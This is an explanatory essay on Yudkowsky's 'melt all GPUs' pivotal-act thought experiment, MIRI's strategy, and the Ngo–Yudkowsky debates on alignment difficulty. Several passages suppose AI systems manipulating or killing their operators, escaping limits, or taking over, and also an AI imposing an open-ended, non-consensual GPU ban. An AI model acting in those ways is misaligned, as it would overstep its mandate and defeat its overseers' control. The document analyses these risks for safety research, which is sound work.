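# The "melt all GPUs" example of a pivotal act

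## Why one AI project was expected to have to stop all the others

"Melt all GPUs" is a thought experiment in which a group of people controls an extremely capable artificial intelligence (AI) that reliably does what they intend. They use it only to build microscopic, self-copying machines that spread through the open air and destroy the world's graphics processing units (GPUs). The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. He introduced it in September 2021 while debating the AI researcher Richard Ngo about how hard it is to make AI safe, and he immediately added that he did not plan to do it.

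GPUs are the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models, so destroying them would, on the example's premise, halt every advanced AI project on Earth. Yudkowsky was worried about projects trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. He considers *alignment* extremely difficult, which means making an AI reliably do what its operators intend, even when it is powerful enough to do otherwise. The microscopic machines in the example are a form of *molecular nanotechnology*, a proposed class of devices built with atomic precision, and nobody has yet built the kind the example needs.

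The example rests on an argument that whoever first builds AGI safely must then use it to stop everyone else from building it unsafely. Yudkowsky set out its basis in 2008, and he and his colleagues worked out most of the rest between 2015 and 2017.

### From a short lead to a decisive act

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could improve its own intelligence, and that each improvement would make the next one possible. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins MIRI's case for taking AI risk seriously with this "intelligence explosion". If such an explosion starts inside one project, that project's system could go from roughly human to far superhuman ability before its rivals' systems reach roughly human ability. This is called a *fast local takeoff* because it happens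 well before anyone else can respond, and in one place.

An AI's lead in intelligence would matter little if it had no effect outside the computer. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) described one imaginable way it could have such an effect. The AI works out how proteins fold, has laboratories make proteins to order, and uses them to assemble a first generation of nanomachines, which build better ones. He guessed that this might take a week. Because atoms are a ready supply of precise parts, self-copying machines could then multiply quickly, and events would move at the AI's speed. Yudkowsky called the result a *first-mover effect*, meaning that the future of life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence.

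The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could get so far ahead, and he and Yudkowsky argued the point at length in 2008. As Yudkowsky recalled it in 2021, Hanson expected developers to have to train AI separately for each domain, with little carrying over. Abilities would then accumulate piecemeal across many firms. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, turned out more general than even Yudkowsky had argued such systems would be, which counts against Hanson on that point. It is weaker evidence that one project could get far ahead, since several firms can build general systems at the same time.

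Even if the leading project succeeds in building an aligned AI, that doesn't make the next project's AI any safer. Yudkowsky had already argued that AIs whose makers deliberately cap their abilities "cancel out of the equation" unless they can defeat uncapped AIs or prevent anyone from building them. As an illustration, assume that each new project carries an independent one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, even after an earlier project has succeeded. The world's chance of surviving ten projects is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, and its chance of surviving twenty is about 12 percent.

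Societies usually manage dangerous activities by using laws and professional norms to get most people to behave well, and by absorbing the damage the rest do. Yudkowsky called this a majoritarian strategy and said it works only if a single defector cannot cause a global catastrophe. If one careless project can kill everyone, either every project on Earth has to cooperate, which he thought impossible, or somebody has to be able to stop the ones that don't.

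In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that, in the best case, only a very few actors would have AGI for roughly three months to two years, and they could agree not to scale it up to the point of disaster. After that, too many others would have it. Somebody would therefore have to use an early AGI before then to end what MIRI calls the *acute risk period*, the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it.

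This later version of the argument makes weaker assumptions than the 2008 one. It requires only that a few actors share a lead of some months, and no AI has to go from protein folding to nanotechnology in a week. It still assumes that defenders with aligned AIs of their own could not contain an AI that goes wrong, and that people could not end the danger by ordinary means. Both premises are contestable. Yudkowsky's only evidence for the second was that he knew of no such means, and he later said that he also knew of no way to do it with AIs too weak to be dangerous.

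The argument so far leaves open what kind of AI the first project should build. MIRI originally wanted to build an AI that would pursue human values in general and on its own initiative, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *sovereign*. According to Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, MIRI and related organisations had by March 2016 become more interested in what Bostrom calls a *genie*, an AGI that carries out short-term goals its users give it.

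*Task-directed AGI*, an entry on Arbital, the online reference work where Yudkowsky and others wrote up alignment concepts, argues for the smaller aim. A task-directed AGI, or "genie", can check with its users before and during the work, and a limited task ends after a bounded amount of effort. Explaining to an AI what counts as curing cancer without killing the patients is hard, but probably simpler than explaining everything that people value. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Limited AGI* that a limited task may also need only limited powers. *Task-directed AGI* describes the hoped-for gain as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns that the people who give a genie its orders face a constant temptation to misuse it.

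Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted even the modest gain. In the discussion beneath the entry, he argued that a genie would be at a great disadvantage because every medium- or long-term decision would have to wait for a human. An AI that predicted what its users would ask for could act immediately, and he expected most of its errors to be harmless. Yudkowsky answered that Christiano was assuming the hard part was solved, which was building an AI that would kill its operators only if it made a mistaken prediction. Yudkowsky put the probability that a sovereign would be much harder to build at somewhat over one half, so he treated the preference for limited tasks as a bet.

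### What counts as a pivotal act

The first project has to carry out a *pivotal act*, which Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have suggested that life from Earth has two stable end states, superintelligence and extinction, and Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* builds on that view. On that view, an action will still matter in a billion years only if it affects which end state arrives or what the superintelligence values. The long time span therefore excludes all other actions, however much good they do in the meantime.

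The term is also "guarded", meaning that Arbital's contributors expected people to stretch it and worded the definition to prevent that. In their example, a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety", and a researcher wants to write about robotic trucks and unemployment because they are confident they can finish that paper. The researcher argues that unemployment slows growth, which makes countries more hostile to one another and an AI arms race harder to avoid. Even if every step is true, the paper would be only one small influence among many, and the definition excludes such influences. It also excludes curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was then unsolved. Even a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies is listed only as a borderline case.

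The threshold for a pivotal act can be illustrated with a card game that Yudkowsky had already used in 2008. AI research is like dealing from a deck in which black aces are disastrous superintelligences, red aces are good ones, and the other cards are lesser AIs such as chess programs and voice assistants. Dealing continues until an ace turns up. In a well-shuffled deck, the chance that the first ace is red equals the share of aces that are red. Adding or removing lesser cards therefore doesn't change the odds, and neither does dealing one percent more slowly. According to Arbital, a card that raised the red share from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but not pivotal. The deck may also hold a joker that permanently prevents any ace from appearing, and destroying all GPUs is an attempt to play it.

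The rule is so strict that it excludes forty separate contributions of one percentage point each, even though together they would shift the odds as far as a single contribution worth forty points. The entry also gives no threshold for what qualifies. Its practical defence of the rule is that nobody can put solid numbers on such effects, and that without a narrow category, money meant for preventing catastrophe would drift towards comfortable topics that universities would study anyway.

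Until November 2021, the definition of a pivotal event also covered disasters. It included anything that would make a large difference a billion years later, so an unaligned AI taking over the universe and an AI preventing that takeover both qualified. People who asked how hard the easiest pivotal act would be could therefore get very different answers, because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. On 16 November, with Yudkowsky's agreement, an editor changed the entry to match how researchers had come to use the term. Pivotal acts are now good by definition, their bad counterparts are called existential catastrophes, and "astronomically significant events" covers both. The confusion is visible in Issa Rice's wiki entry *Pivotal act*, which lists the GPU example and includes, among the things to clarify, whether the term also covers destroying the world.

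### Fifty fast researchers and a theorem prover

In Arbital's most developed example of a pivotal act, which involves no destruction, a project has a genie that can design and build nanotechnology but does not model human minds in much detail. The operators ask it for a device that scans human brains and simulates them at high speed, with as little error as possible. They then scan fifty researchers and run the simulations at 10,000 times normal speed.

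Fifty people at that speed do 500,000 researcher-years of work each calendar year. Each of them lives through about 27 years in one day and 2,500 years in three months, the short end of Yudkowsky's window. The time each person has matters as much as the total, because half a million ordinary researchers would supply the same number of researcher-years, but each would have only one year to form an idea, test it and discover that it was wrong.

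Running the fifty simulated people would not by itself save the world, since they might fail to solve alignment. It would count as pivotal because it would give them practically unlimited time to check their work, whereas without the device the same people would be racing the rest of the world at equal speed. No other source would supply even one researcher with that much time. In the card game, this corresponds to changing the share of red aces while the dealing continues. The example assumes that the simulated people stay sane, and Arbital lists accurate brain simulation among the unsolved problems of building a genie.

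A machine that only proves theorems looks far safer, and it might achieve more in mathematics. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue in which Alice proposes ever more restricted AIs and Bob finds fault with each. She ends with a sealed system that reports only whether it has found a proof of a given statement from the standard axioms of set theory. Bob agrees that this might work but objects that nobody could do anything decisive with it. He says that if MIRI had always had such a machine, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own work would be ahead by "maybe a week or a month", because most of that work is thinking up theorems rather than proving them. Alice suggests letting the machine propose theorems too. Bob replies that it would then no longer be safe, because it would have many ways to influence the design of later AIs.

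One commenter on the dialogue observed that the sealed machine is equivalent to a good solver for logical puzzles in which the task is to find values that satisfy a set of constraints. A user could extract a whole solution from yes-or-no answers by asking whether a solution exists that starts with 1, or with 0, and then moving to the next digit. The machine could therefore produce designs as well as yes-or-no answers, provided that its users could state exactly what a good design must satisfy, which nobody could do for an aligned AI. This supports Bob's conclusion, though the obstacle is the missing specification rather than the narrow output.

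Arbital turns the contrast into two conditions for any alternative to aligned AI. The alternative must be easier or safer than the easiest pivotal use of an aligned AI, and its success must open a clear path to victory. The oracle meets only the first condition. Yudkowsky left open the possibility that this could change. When Ngo asked him in 2021 about AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing anyone, he answered that a way to save the world with such an AI would immediately become the obvious thing to research, but he did not know of one.

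### MIRI's strategy statement of 2017

The argument became an institutional position in December 2017, when MIRI (2017) included a strategic statement in its appeal to donors. Earlier that year, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff had concluded that AGI was likely to arrive sooner than they had thought. The December statement works backwards. MIRI's staff started from a good long-run outcome, looked for the likeliest way it could come about, and repeated the question until they reached something that people could do at the time. The result has eight steps:

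1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is and brings it about.
2. To do so without haste, it first has a stable period in which to gain knowledge and judgement.
3. Before the stable period can begin, the acute risk period ends.
4. Some risk-reducing technology ends it.
5. Task-directed AGI develops that technology, by automating a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks.
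6. The AGI is aligned and has only the abilities that the job requires.
7. The project that builds it has a technological lead and understands in detail how its system solves problems.
8. AGI developers have steered early on towards designs that people can understand and align.

Steps 3 to 5 describe a pivotal act, although the statement does not use the term. A limited task was supposed to be enough because the larger decisions came in later steps. MIRI expected anyone who rushed to lock in a particular vision of the best future to make catastrophic mistakes, so the first project was meant only to remove the time pressure. That project still needed tight security, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good and a long enough lead to allow time for safety work. MIRI believed that no existing project met all its conditions.

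Some readers took the list for MIRI's own plan to build AGI. Rob Bensinger explained in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things went well, and that MIRI's research addressed step 8. He also clarified that "minimal" in "minimal aligned AGI" referred to the system's abilities and didn't give developers permission to do the minimum of alignment work. The aim was to limit those abilities because each additional one that developers must align adds difficulty and another way to fail.

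For step 4, MIRI wrote that a number of plausible future technologies could end the acute risk period, but it named none. When a reader asked for the further explanation that the statement had promised, Bensinger replied that some of the topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it felt comfortable publishing. The GPU example gave a concrete act for this step, though Yudkowsky said it was not the act he had in mind.

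## How the example was introduced in September 2021

On 5 September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky began a debate in a private Discord channel, with Nate Soares of MIRI moderating. Ngo, who worked on plans for governing AI, agreed that it would be very hard for people to align arbitrarily capable AIs. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky because he expected AIs to do most of the work at some point. He asked which AIs Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult.

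Yudkowsky answered that even if people solved enough social problems to get a window of three months to two years in which only a few actors had AGI, somebody would have to use an AI during that window to keep the world safe afterwards. He argued that this must take superintelligence, because otherwise people could do it right away, and he could see no way for them to do so. The AIs that mattered were therefore the ones able to do this job, even if weaker ones might be easier to align.

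In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a group chat from the same month, Yudkowsky explained why he expected the window to close. He thought DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would probably get AGI first and someone else about a year later, and both might hold back. About two years after that, the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI researchers, home hobbyists and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another. He did not see how the world could survive after that. In his view, even a handful of major governments could not stop the spread unless they were willing to start nuclear wars.

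In the group chat, Yudkowsky also said that an aligned AGI able to build mature nanosystems would be powerful enough to save the world, but he did not mention GPUs. GPUs came up nine minutes into the debate with Ngo. MIRI (2021) posted the group chat on its blog on 11 November and published the debate the same month. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he "usually" got around a problem with this example, so he had probably used it before, perhaps only in private. No earlier published use has come to light, and Issa Rice's wiki entry cites the debate as the source.

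### What the example was for

Yudkowsky's wording was "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." He used the example partly to show how much ability an AI would need to end the danger. An AI that could do this would be far better than people at molecular-scale engineering, and he thought any act that could end the danger needed about that much ability. In June 2022 he called the example a mild overestimate of the ability needed. On 8 September 2021 he told Ngo that the only decisive use he could think of for an AI barely smarter than a human was to build a fully aligned AI, but that people could trust it with that job only if it was already fully aligned. If human ability were enough for some other act, he said, he would be gathering the smartest people alive to carry it out.

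The example also shows how far a pivotal act is from accepted politics, since melting every GPU would destroy property in every country without the owners' consent. Yudkowsky said that no sufficiently powerful act was inside the *Overton window*, the range of policies that people can propose in public without others dismissing them as unthinkable. He suspected that such acts might be unacceptable even within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

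The example is a deliberately inaccurate guide to how hard the alignment problem is. Machines loose in the open air would have to handle the real world's full complexity, and making them damage only GPUs would take "tons and tons of alignment work". Yudkowsky said people should do something else instead. He had a particular act in mind that he considered easier to align and outside the Overton window, but he never named it in the debate. The closest he came was saying he hoped humanity could survive by using a superintelligence only for "engineering nanosystems".

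Melting GPUs was not Yudkowsky's real candidate, so he could tell anyone who asked "How dare you?!" that he did not plan to do it. But this denial ruled out only that act, and in the same message he said the act he preferred had the same political problem. Readers later disagreed about whether the denial reassured anyone.

Keeping the preferred act secret also weakens his argument. Others can consider how capable an AI must be to melt the world's GPUs, but they can't judge whether the secret act would be equally decisive or how much easier it would be to align an AI to do it. The example therefore doesn't establish the minimum that an AI would have to do, which is what Ngo wanted to discuss.

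### Ngo's alternatives

An AI is easy to make safe if it doesn't have to accomplish anything. Arbital gives the examples of Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The hard part is finding a pivotal act for which an AI needs only some abilities and is much safer without the others. Ngo suggested several kinds of limited AI. Yudkowsky said he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock could save the world, and he kept asking what anyone would do with the AIs Ngo suggested.

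Ngo's first example was an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that it would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, and he thought both were more dangerous than engineering nanosystems. He added that anyone who could align such an AI could have carried out some other pivotal act earlier, with less advanced alignment methods. Ngo objected that research means solving intellectual problems rather than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky thought this distinction offered no protection, because every output of an AI affects the world and any mind that understands certain subjects can easily find dangerous strategies. He guessed that the first workable alignment method would be 98 percent keeping the AI away from such subjects and 2 percent getting it to think about one dangerous subject without coming up with a plan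 that kills people.

Yudkowsky was much more receptive to an AI that only proves theorems. Ngo imagined training one with a second system that sets it problems, and thought it could far surpass human mathematicians without acquiring goals about the real world. Yudkowsky partly agreed, but pointed out that mathematics involves goals, since people prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. A theorem prover would therefore need a component to direct its search, like the one in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. He thought this component might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself.

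Yudkowsky described a case in which such a system would be enough. Suppose aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It would then be reasonable to try to build a system that memorised a vast number of simple proof patterns and searched through them, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out. He knew of no real-world act for which a proof would be enough.

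Pattern recognition had the same problem. Ngo argued that people pursue goals because evolution gave them emotions and rewards, and that a mind without these might be much safer and nearly as good at recognising patterns. Yudkowsky said that if anyone could find a pivotal act that needed only pattern recognition, he would give it the same priority as one that needed only mathematics. He was less interested in systems that only predict text. He thought they would be useful for a pivotal act only if predicting text about deep reasoning gave them fully general abilities, and that they would then be no safer than other general systems.

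They also discussed AIs that do science, which Yudkowsky considered significantly harder to make safe than theorem provers. A computer can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. An AI scientist must also form hypotheses about the real world. Designing experiments requires planning as well, because the AI must look for a set-up whose results would distinguish between hypotheses. Ngo suggested giving the AI only data it had no part in collecting, such as results from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Yudkowsky agreed that this would really reduce the danger, to somewhere between that of mathematics and ordinary science, but he could not see a pivotal act that needed only this ability.

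Ngo also suggested an AI that reasons well for hours or days but loses track of what it is doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky already considered this kind of limit one of the obvious precautions, but he doubted that such precautions would be enough. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words), had then worked on passages of about 4,000.

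On 8 September Ngo turned to acts that would work through governments. One was to monitor all potential AGI projects closely enough that the United States and China could run a joint project without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Yudkowsky answered that countries do not behave that way and would accept only monitoring that was too weak. He also asked why people could not do it now, since the AI was contributing so little. Ngo also suggested producing arguments, demonstrations or proofs that would frighten leaders into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky called this superhuman manipulation and said it was about the worst ability to try to align. His objection is a poor answer to demonstrations and proofs, which could persuade leaders simply by being correct.

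Ngo did not press the point, because he thought he and Yudkowsky had more to contribute on how minds work than on geopolitics. As a result, they hardly examined the premise that governments could not end the danger by ordinary means. Ngo had complained on the first day that talking in terms of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default", but he agreed to do so for the sake of the discussion.

### Red cars and blue cars

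Yudkowsky expected an AI trained for a useful task to acquire dangerous abilities as well, and compared it to a system trained to drive red cars. Driving a red car is almost the same as driving a blue one, so any training that produces a very good driver of red cars also produces a driver of blue ones. Developers might teach the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but just leaving blue cars out of its training would not make it unable to drive them. In the GPU example, designing nanomachines corresponds to driving red cars, and outwitting the AI's operators corresponds to driving blue ones.

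His claim was about what developers would build first, and he said repeatedly that it was not about what is possible. He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could even build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. But he expected that *gradient descent*, the standard way of training neural networks by many small adjustments, would probably produce a general driver before one that could handle only red cars.

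Yudkowsky's evidence came from human evolution. Natural selection favored people who were good at chipping flint handaxes and scheming against one another, yet the resulting brains could also build nuclear power plants, a skill that had never been selected for. Ngo answered that humans had evolved under special pressures. Early humans had to survive in the wild and compete for power, and genes pass on so little knowledge that every child must relearn what its parents knew. Training a neural network on mathematics involves none of these pressures, so Ngo expected it to be much easier to build an AI with Einstein's ability at science than one equally good at taking over the world. GPT-3 seemed to support his view, since it could do many reasoning tasks but hardly pursued goals at all.

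Each man also thought that ignorance was misleading the other. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what proving theorems involves will overestimate how separate it is from other abilities. Ngo said that the bias also runs the other way, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. The concession matters because the comparison with cars assumes that designing nanomachines and manipulating people are as similar as driving two cars that differ only in paint. That was the point in dispute, and nobody had shown it.

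Ngo next asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99 percent of its time on its assigned problem and 1 percent on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent even 1 percent of its time working out how to kill its operators, and that it must never finish such a thought. He also didn't think it would help if the AI only wrote plans for people to follow. He argued that the danger comes from how much the AI must understand to find a plan that works, and that a program that plans for imaginary situations will plan for the real one as soon as somebody gives it the real situation as input.

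Yudkowsky answered "Perhaps, but not by default" when asked whether an AI could be good only at designing nanosystems, without also being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people. He admitted that he might be unable to explain how he knew. He thought a lot might depend on Ngo's question of how designing nanotechnology differs from predicting the shapes of proteins, as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 does. Yudkowsky did not believe that the two tasks required the same kind of thinking, but he said that if they did, people might be able to design nanosystems safely with a successor to AlphaFold 2.

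### Could shallow thinking invent nanotechnology?

Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to this question in a conversation published in February 2022. By then they were calling GPT-3's abilities "shallow", meaning it had memorised a huge number of simple patterns and recombined them. Deep thinking would also solve problems unlike any in the training material. If shallow thinking were enough to invent nanotechnology, an AI might be able to carry out something like the GPU example without becoming dangerous in the way Yudkowsky feared.

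In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo had started by observing that AIs had met several "grand challenges", such as chess, while being far less general than people expected. According to MIRI's index of the conversations, he expected narrow AI to become superhuman at many types of scientific research. He argued that before AGI arrives, AIs will be better at research than the least able people, who are also generally intelligent and have brains built much like Einstein's. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of narrow AI fell in the small gap between those people and Einstein. Yudkowsky replied that the limit probably lay below even the least able people, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

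They could not agree on a way to test it. Ngo proposed giving people of low measured intelligence an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's on questions such as what happens to inflation when a government prints money. Yudkowsky said the comparison was unfair because GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook. He also thought fluent sentences about economics were about as relevant to scientific talent as a calculator's arithmetic. He would not have accepted well-reviewed scientific papers as a test either, because he had little faith in peer review. Ngo pointed out that this made it harder to find a test on which their predictions would differ.

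Ngo asked what kind of thinking inventing nanotechnology would require. Yudkowsky said that inventors would have to throw away old generalisations, find new ways to represent their questions, and work out which questions to ask and how to answer them. They would be working in unfamiliar fields where simulating a billion training examples would take too much computation. He then asked why an AI that could do all this would fail to notice that the world contains people, or that it exists.

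Ngo found this fairly persuasive, though he expected people to keep finding clever ways to make narrow systems do more of the work. If a field had too few training examples, for instance, they might train another system to supply them. Yudkowsky objected that the second system would lack those examples too. They also disagreed about the history of engineering. Ngo suggested that people had built early engines without relying much on deep principles, and Yudkowsky answered that steam engines did not work until the mathematics of heat had been developed. The history supports Ngo, since Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines.

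Yudkowsky was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not produce sound scientific papers, and he thought the same, with less confidence, of a GPT-5 that had GPT-3's architecture with more layers and more training. If people used shallow systems to write such papers within five years, he would suspect that the systems had become deep. He could imagine a skilled scientist that has 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but it would surprise him. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and the first forecast held. The second is harder to judge, because developers have since trained their models extensively to reason through problems, not just made them larger.

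Ngo and Yudkowsky mostly agreed about mathematics. Ngo predicted that it would be like Go, and that AI could therefore do it shallowly, though developers would need some new techniques. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, but perhaps not as shallow as Go, and he noted that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics. He said he would be very surprised if keeping up with the most advanced human mathematics was harder than developing nanotechnology.

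### The theorem prover arrives

AI now proves major theorems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

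This is very close to the machine-readable proof of a famous conjecture that the aliens ask for in Yudkowsky's story. He had said he would pursue this ability at once if a proof alone could save the world. The ability now exists, but no one yet knows of a theorem whose proof would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Arbital gave proving the Riemann hypothesis as one example of an achievement that would not be pivotal, and proving it has not changed the competition between AI projects. So far this supports Yudkowsky's consistent objection that the theorem prover lacked a use.

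The other half of Ngo's question was whether AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, and it has since done so. Yudkowsky had not ruled this out, but he had said that he wouldn't know how to build such an AI safely. Other people have built one that has not caused a catastrophe, which counts modestly in Ngo's favour.

The proof is weaker evidence about red and blue cars. Ngo had imagined a system that understands mathematics and perhaps some other sciences, whereas Claude is a general-purpose AI that also writes software and carries out long tasks on its own. Claude gained its mathematical ability along with many others, as Yudkowsky would expect. But Anthropic deliberately trained Claude to have those other abilities, so they don't show that a system trained only on mathematics would have acquired them too.

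The proof also doesn't show whether Claude's thinking is shallow or deep. In 2021, Soares had made a claim that could more clearly be proved wrong, in a passage that introduces the group chat published that November. He wrote that really good theorem proving would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI", which implies that little now separates AI from the abilities Yudkowsky was worried about. If Ngo was right that mathematics is like Go, the proof is much weaker evidence about how soon an AI could invent nanotechnology.

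## What melting every GPU would take, and whether it would be enough

In November 2021, soon after MIRI published the group chat, a reader asked about launching a nuclear weapon at every advanced chip factory on Earth, a cruder way to stop AI that governments could carry out without any AI. Yudkowsky answered that this would be a big event but not a pivotal one, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories or improved algorithms enough to build AGI on the surviving GPUs. The reader replied that ten years would matter a great deal to anyone who expected AI to kill everyone within six months to two years, since people would have five to twenty times as long to solve alignment.

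Yudkowsky said that the GPU example would count as a pivotal act if the nanomachines melted all the GPU farms and prevented anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend work on AGI until somebody chose to lift the ban, whereas bombing GPU factories would only cause an expensive delay. When Ngo and Yudkowsky first discussed the example that September, Yudkowsky mentioned only the melting. The lasting ban is what makes the act pivotal, and it also causes many of the difficulties that readers later raised.

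### Six jobs

With the ban included, the task has six parts:

1. An AI designs machines that can copy themselves and work in the open air.
2. The machines spread across the planet.
3. They find computing hardware wherever it is, including hardware in storage.
4. They tell GPUs from all other chips.
5. They destroy the GPUs without harming people or anything people depend on.
6. They stay on guard and destroy any forbidden system that people build later.

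Designing the machines may prove impossible, since nobody has built anything like them. Spreading them is easier to imagine, because bacteria already copy themselves and drift around the world, but no bacterium seeks out a particular kind of computer. One reader accepted that "blind" self-copying machines were possible but thought that machines able to seek out processors could be much harder to make.

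Malicious software could not easily do the job instead. Around 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, which spin so fast that bad instructions can make them tear themselves apart. It targeted one known type of equipment, yet by a common estimate it destroyed only about a tenth of the centrifuges. Few GPUs have a flaw that would let software wreck them, and a worm cannot reach GPUs that are still in their boxes.

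The act is hard to align mainly because the machines must recognise GPUs, spare people and enforce the ban. One reader asked whether the machines would destroy every computer that does more than 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and how they would know what a computer is. That rule would need an exception for people, because some estimates put the human brain at about that speed. Melting only GPUs could also kill people, because hospital scanners use them to process images and some cars use them to help detect pedestrians.

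In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal feat of engineering with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought nearly all the difficulty was in getting an AI that isn't almost certain to kill everyone. He was therefore applying a very low standard when he called the GPU example too hard to align.

Having an AI enforce a ban on GPUs conflicts with one of the precautions meant to make a limited AI safer, which is that its task ends after a bounded amount of effort. A ban that must hold for decades has no natural end. A reader pointed out that an AI whose goal is a world without GPUs might notice that people keep making them, and conclude that the surest way to reach its goal is to kill everyone.

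The other precaution was to keep the AI from thinking about minds, including those of its programmers and other AIs. Yudkowsky preferred an AGI that would think only about nanotechnology and a single use for it. If it started reasoning about minds, an alarm would go off and the operators would abandon that whole line of research. An AI that enforces a chip ban would have trouble working this way, because it would have to anticipate what chip designers will try next.

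### Could anyone build the machines?

In a written exchange in September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky briefly compared designing such machines with doing mathematics. Yudkowsky was "pretty fine" with the idea that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but less comfortable with the idea that it might design nanomachinery that protein-built factories could make. He called this design task a different order of problem and thought it no coincidence that only the nanomachinery offered a path to a pivotal act.

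Yudkowsky's confidence that such machines are possible rests largely on the work of the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked it out technically in *Nanosystems* (1992). The ribosome, a molecular machine in living cells, assembles proteins by following instructions, which shows that molecular machines can build things to order. Proteins, however, are flexible chains that depend on weak forces to hold their shape. Drexler calculated that machine parts with strong chemical bonds running all the way through them, as in diamond, could be far stiffer and faster. Yudkowsky says such machines would be to bacteria as aeroplanes are to birds.

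This is a good reason to think that physics permits the machines, but it doesn't show how to build them with present-day tools. Yudkowsky responds by treating nanotechnology as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. Because it would be smarter than he is, he expects it to manage at least what he can already imagine from reading Drexler, and perhaps something better. This argument still works as a warning about hostile AI if nanotechnology fails, because such an AI could use robots or some other means. It gives less support to the GPU example, because a hostile AI needs only some way to win, while the operators need a tool precise enough to destroy GPUs and leave almost everything else alone.

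In 2023 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the research behind the "diamondoid bacteria" that Yudkowsky often mentions. Only a few people had seriously tried to build diamond structures atom by atom, and their laboratory work had faded out without producing one. Titotal thought developing such machines would take a long programme of experiments, but did not call them impossible.

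Readers then argued about how much of that programme an AI could skip by thinking. One sceptic, who runs a company trying to build Drexler's kind of machine, expects the work to take years. Researchers usually simulate such structures with density functional theory, which estimates how electrons arrange themselves around atoms. Doubling the size of the simulated system makes the computation take about eight times as long. The standard versions also handle badly one kind of weak attraction between molecules, which matters a great deal when tiny parts slide past each other. Corrections exist, but researchers have to check them against experiments. According to the sceptic, simulations of diamond-building reactions had given very precise predictions that then failed in the laboratory.

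Another reader answered that a superintelligence would not have to simulate everything. It could find patterns in existing data that people had missed, invent faster approximations, or keep to designs whose behaviour is easier to predict. It could also email a laboratory and ask for the most useful measurement. The sceptic replied that there was little data to learn from, that many published results in the field were unreliable, and that no laboratory was equipped to run the relevant experiments without years of preparation.

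A third participant proposed a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the best human scientists and engineers have perfect memories and a billion years to think, but limited computing power and effectively no useful experiments. This participant gave them about a 40 percent chance of designing working nanotechnology. The sceptic gave them no chance, and compared their task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, which no amount of thinking can settle. The comparison is too strong, since physics constrains molecules far more than it constrains a person's choice of fingers. Still, it shows that the two disagree about whether existing knowledge narrows the possible designs enough for the first attempt to work.

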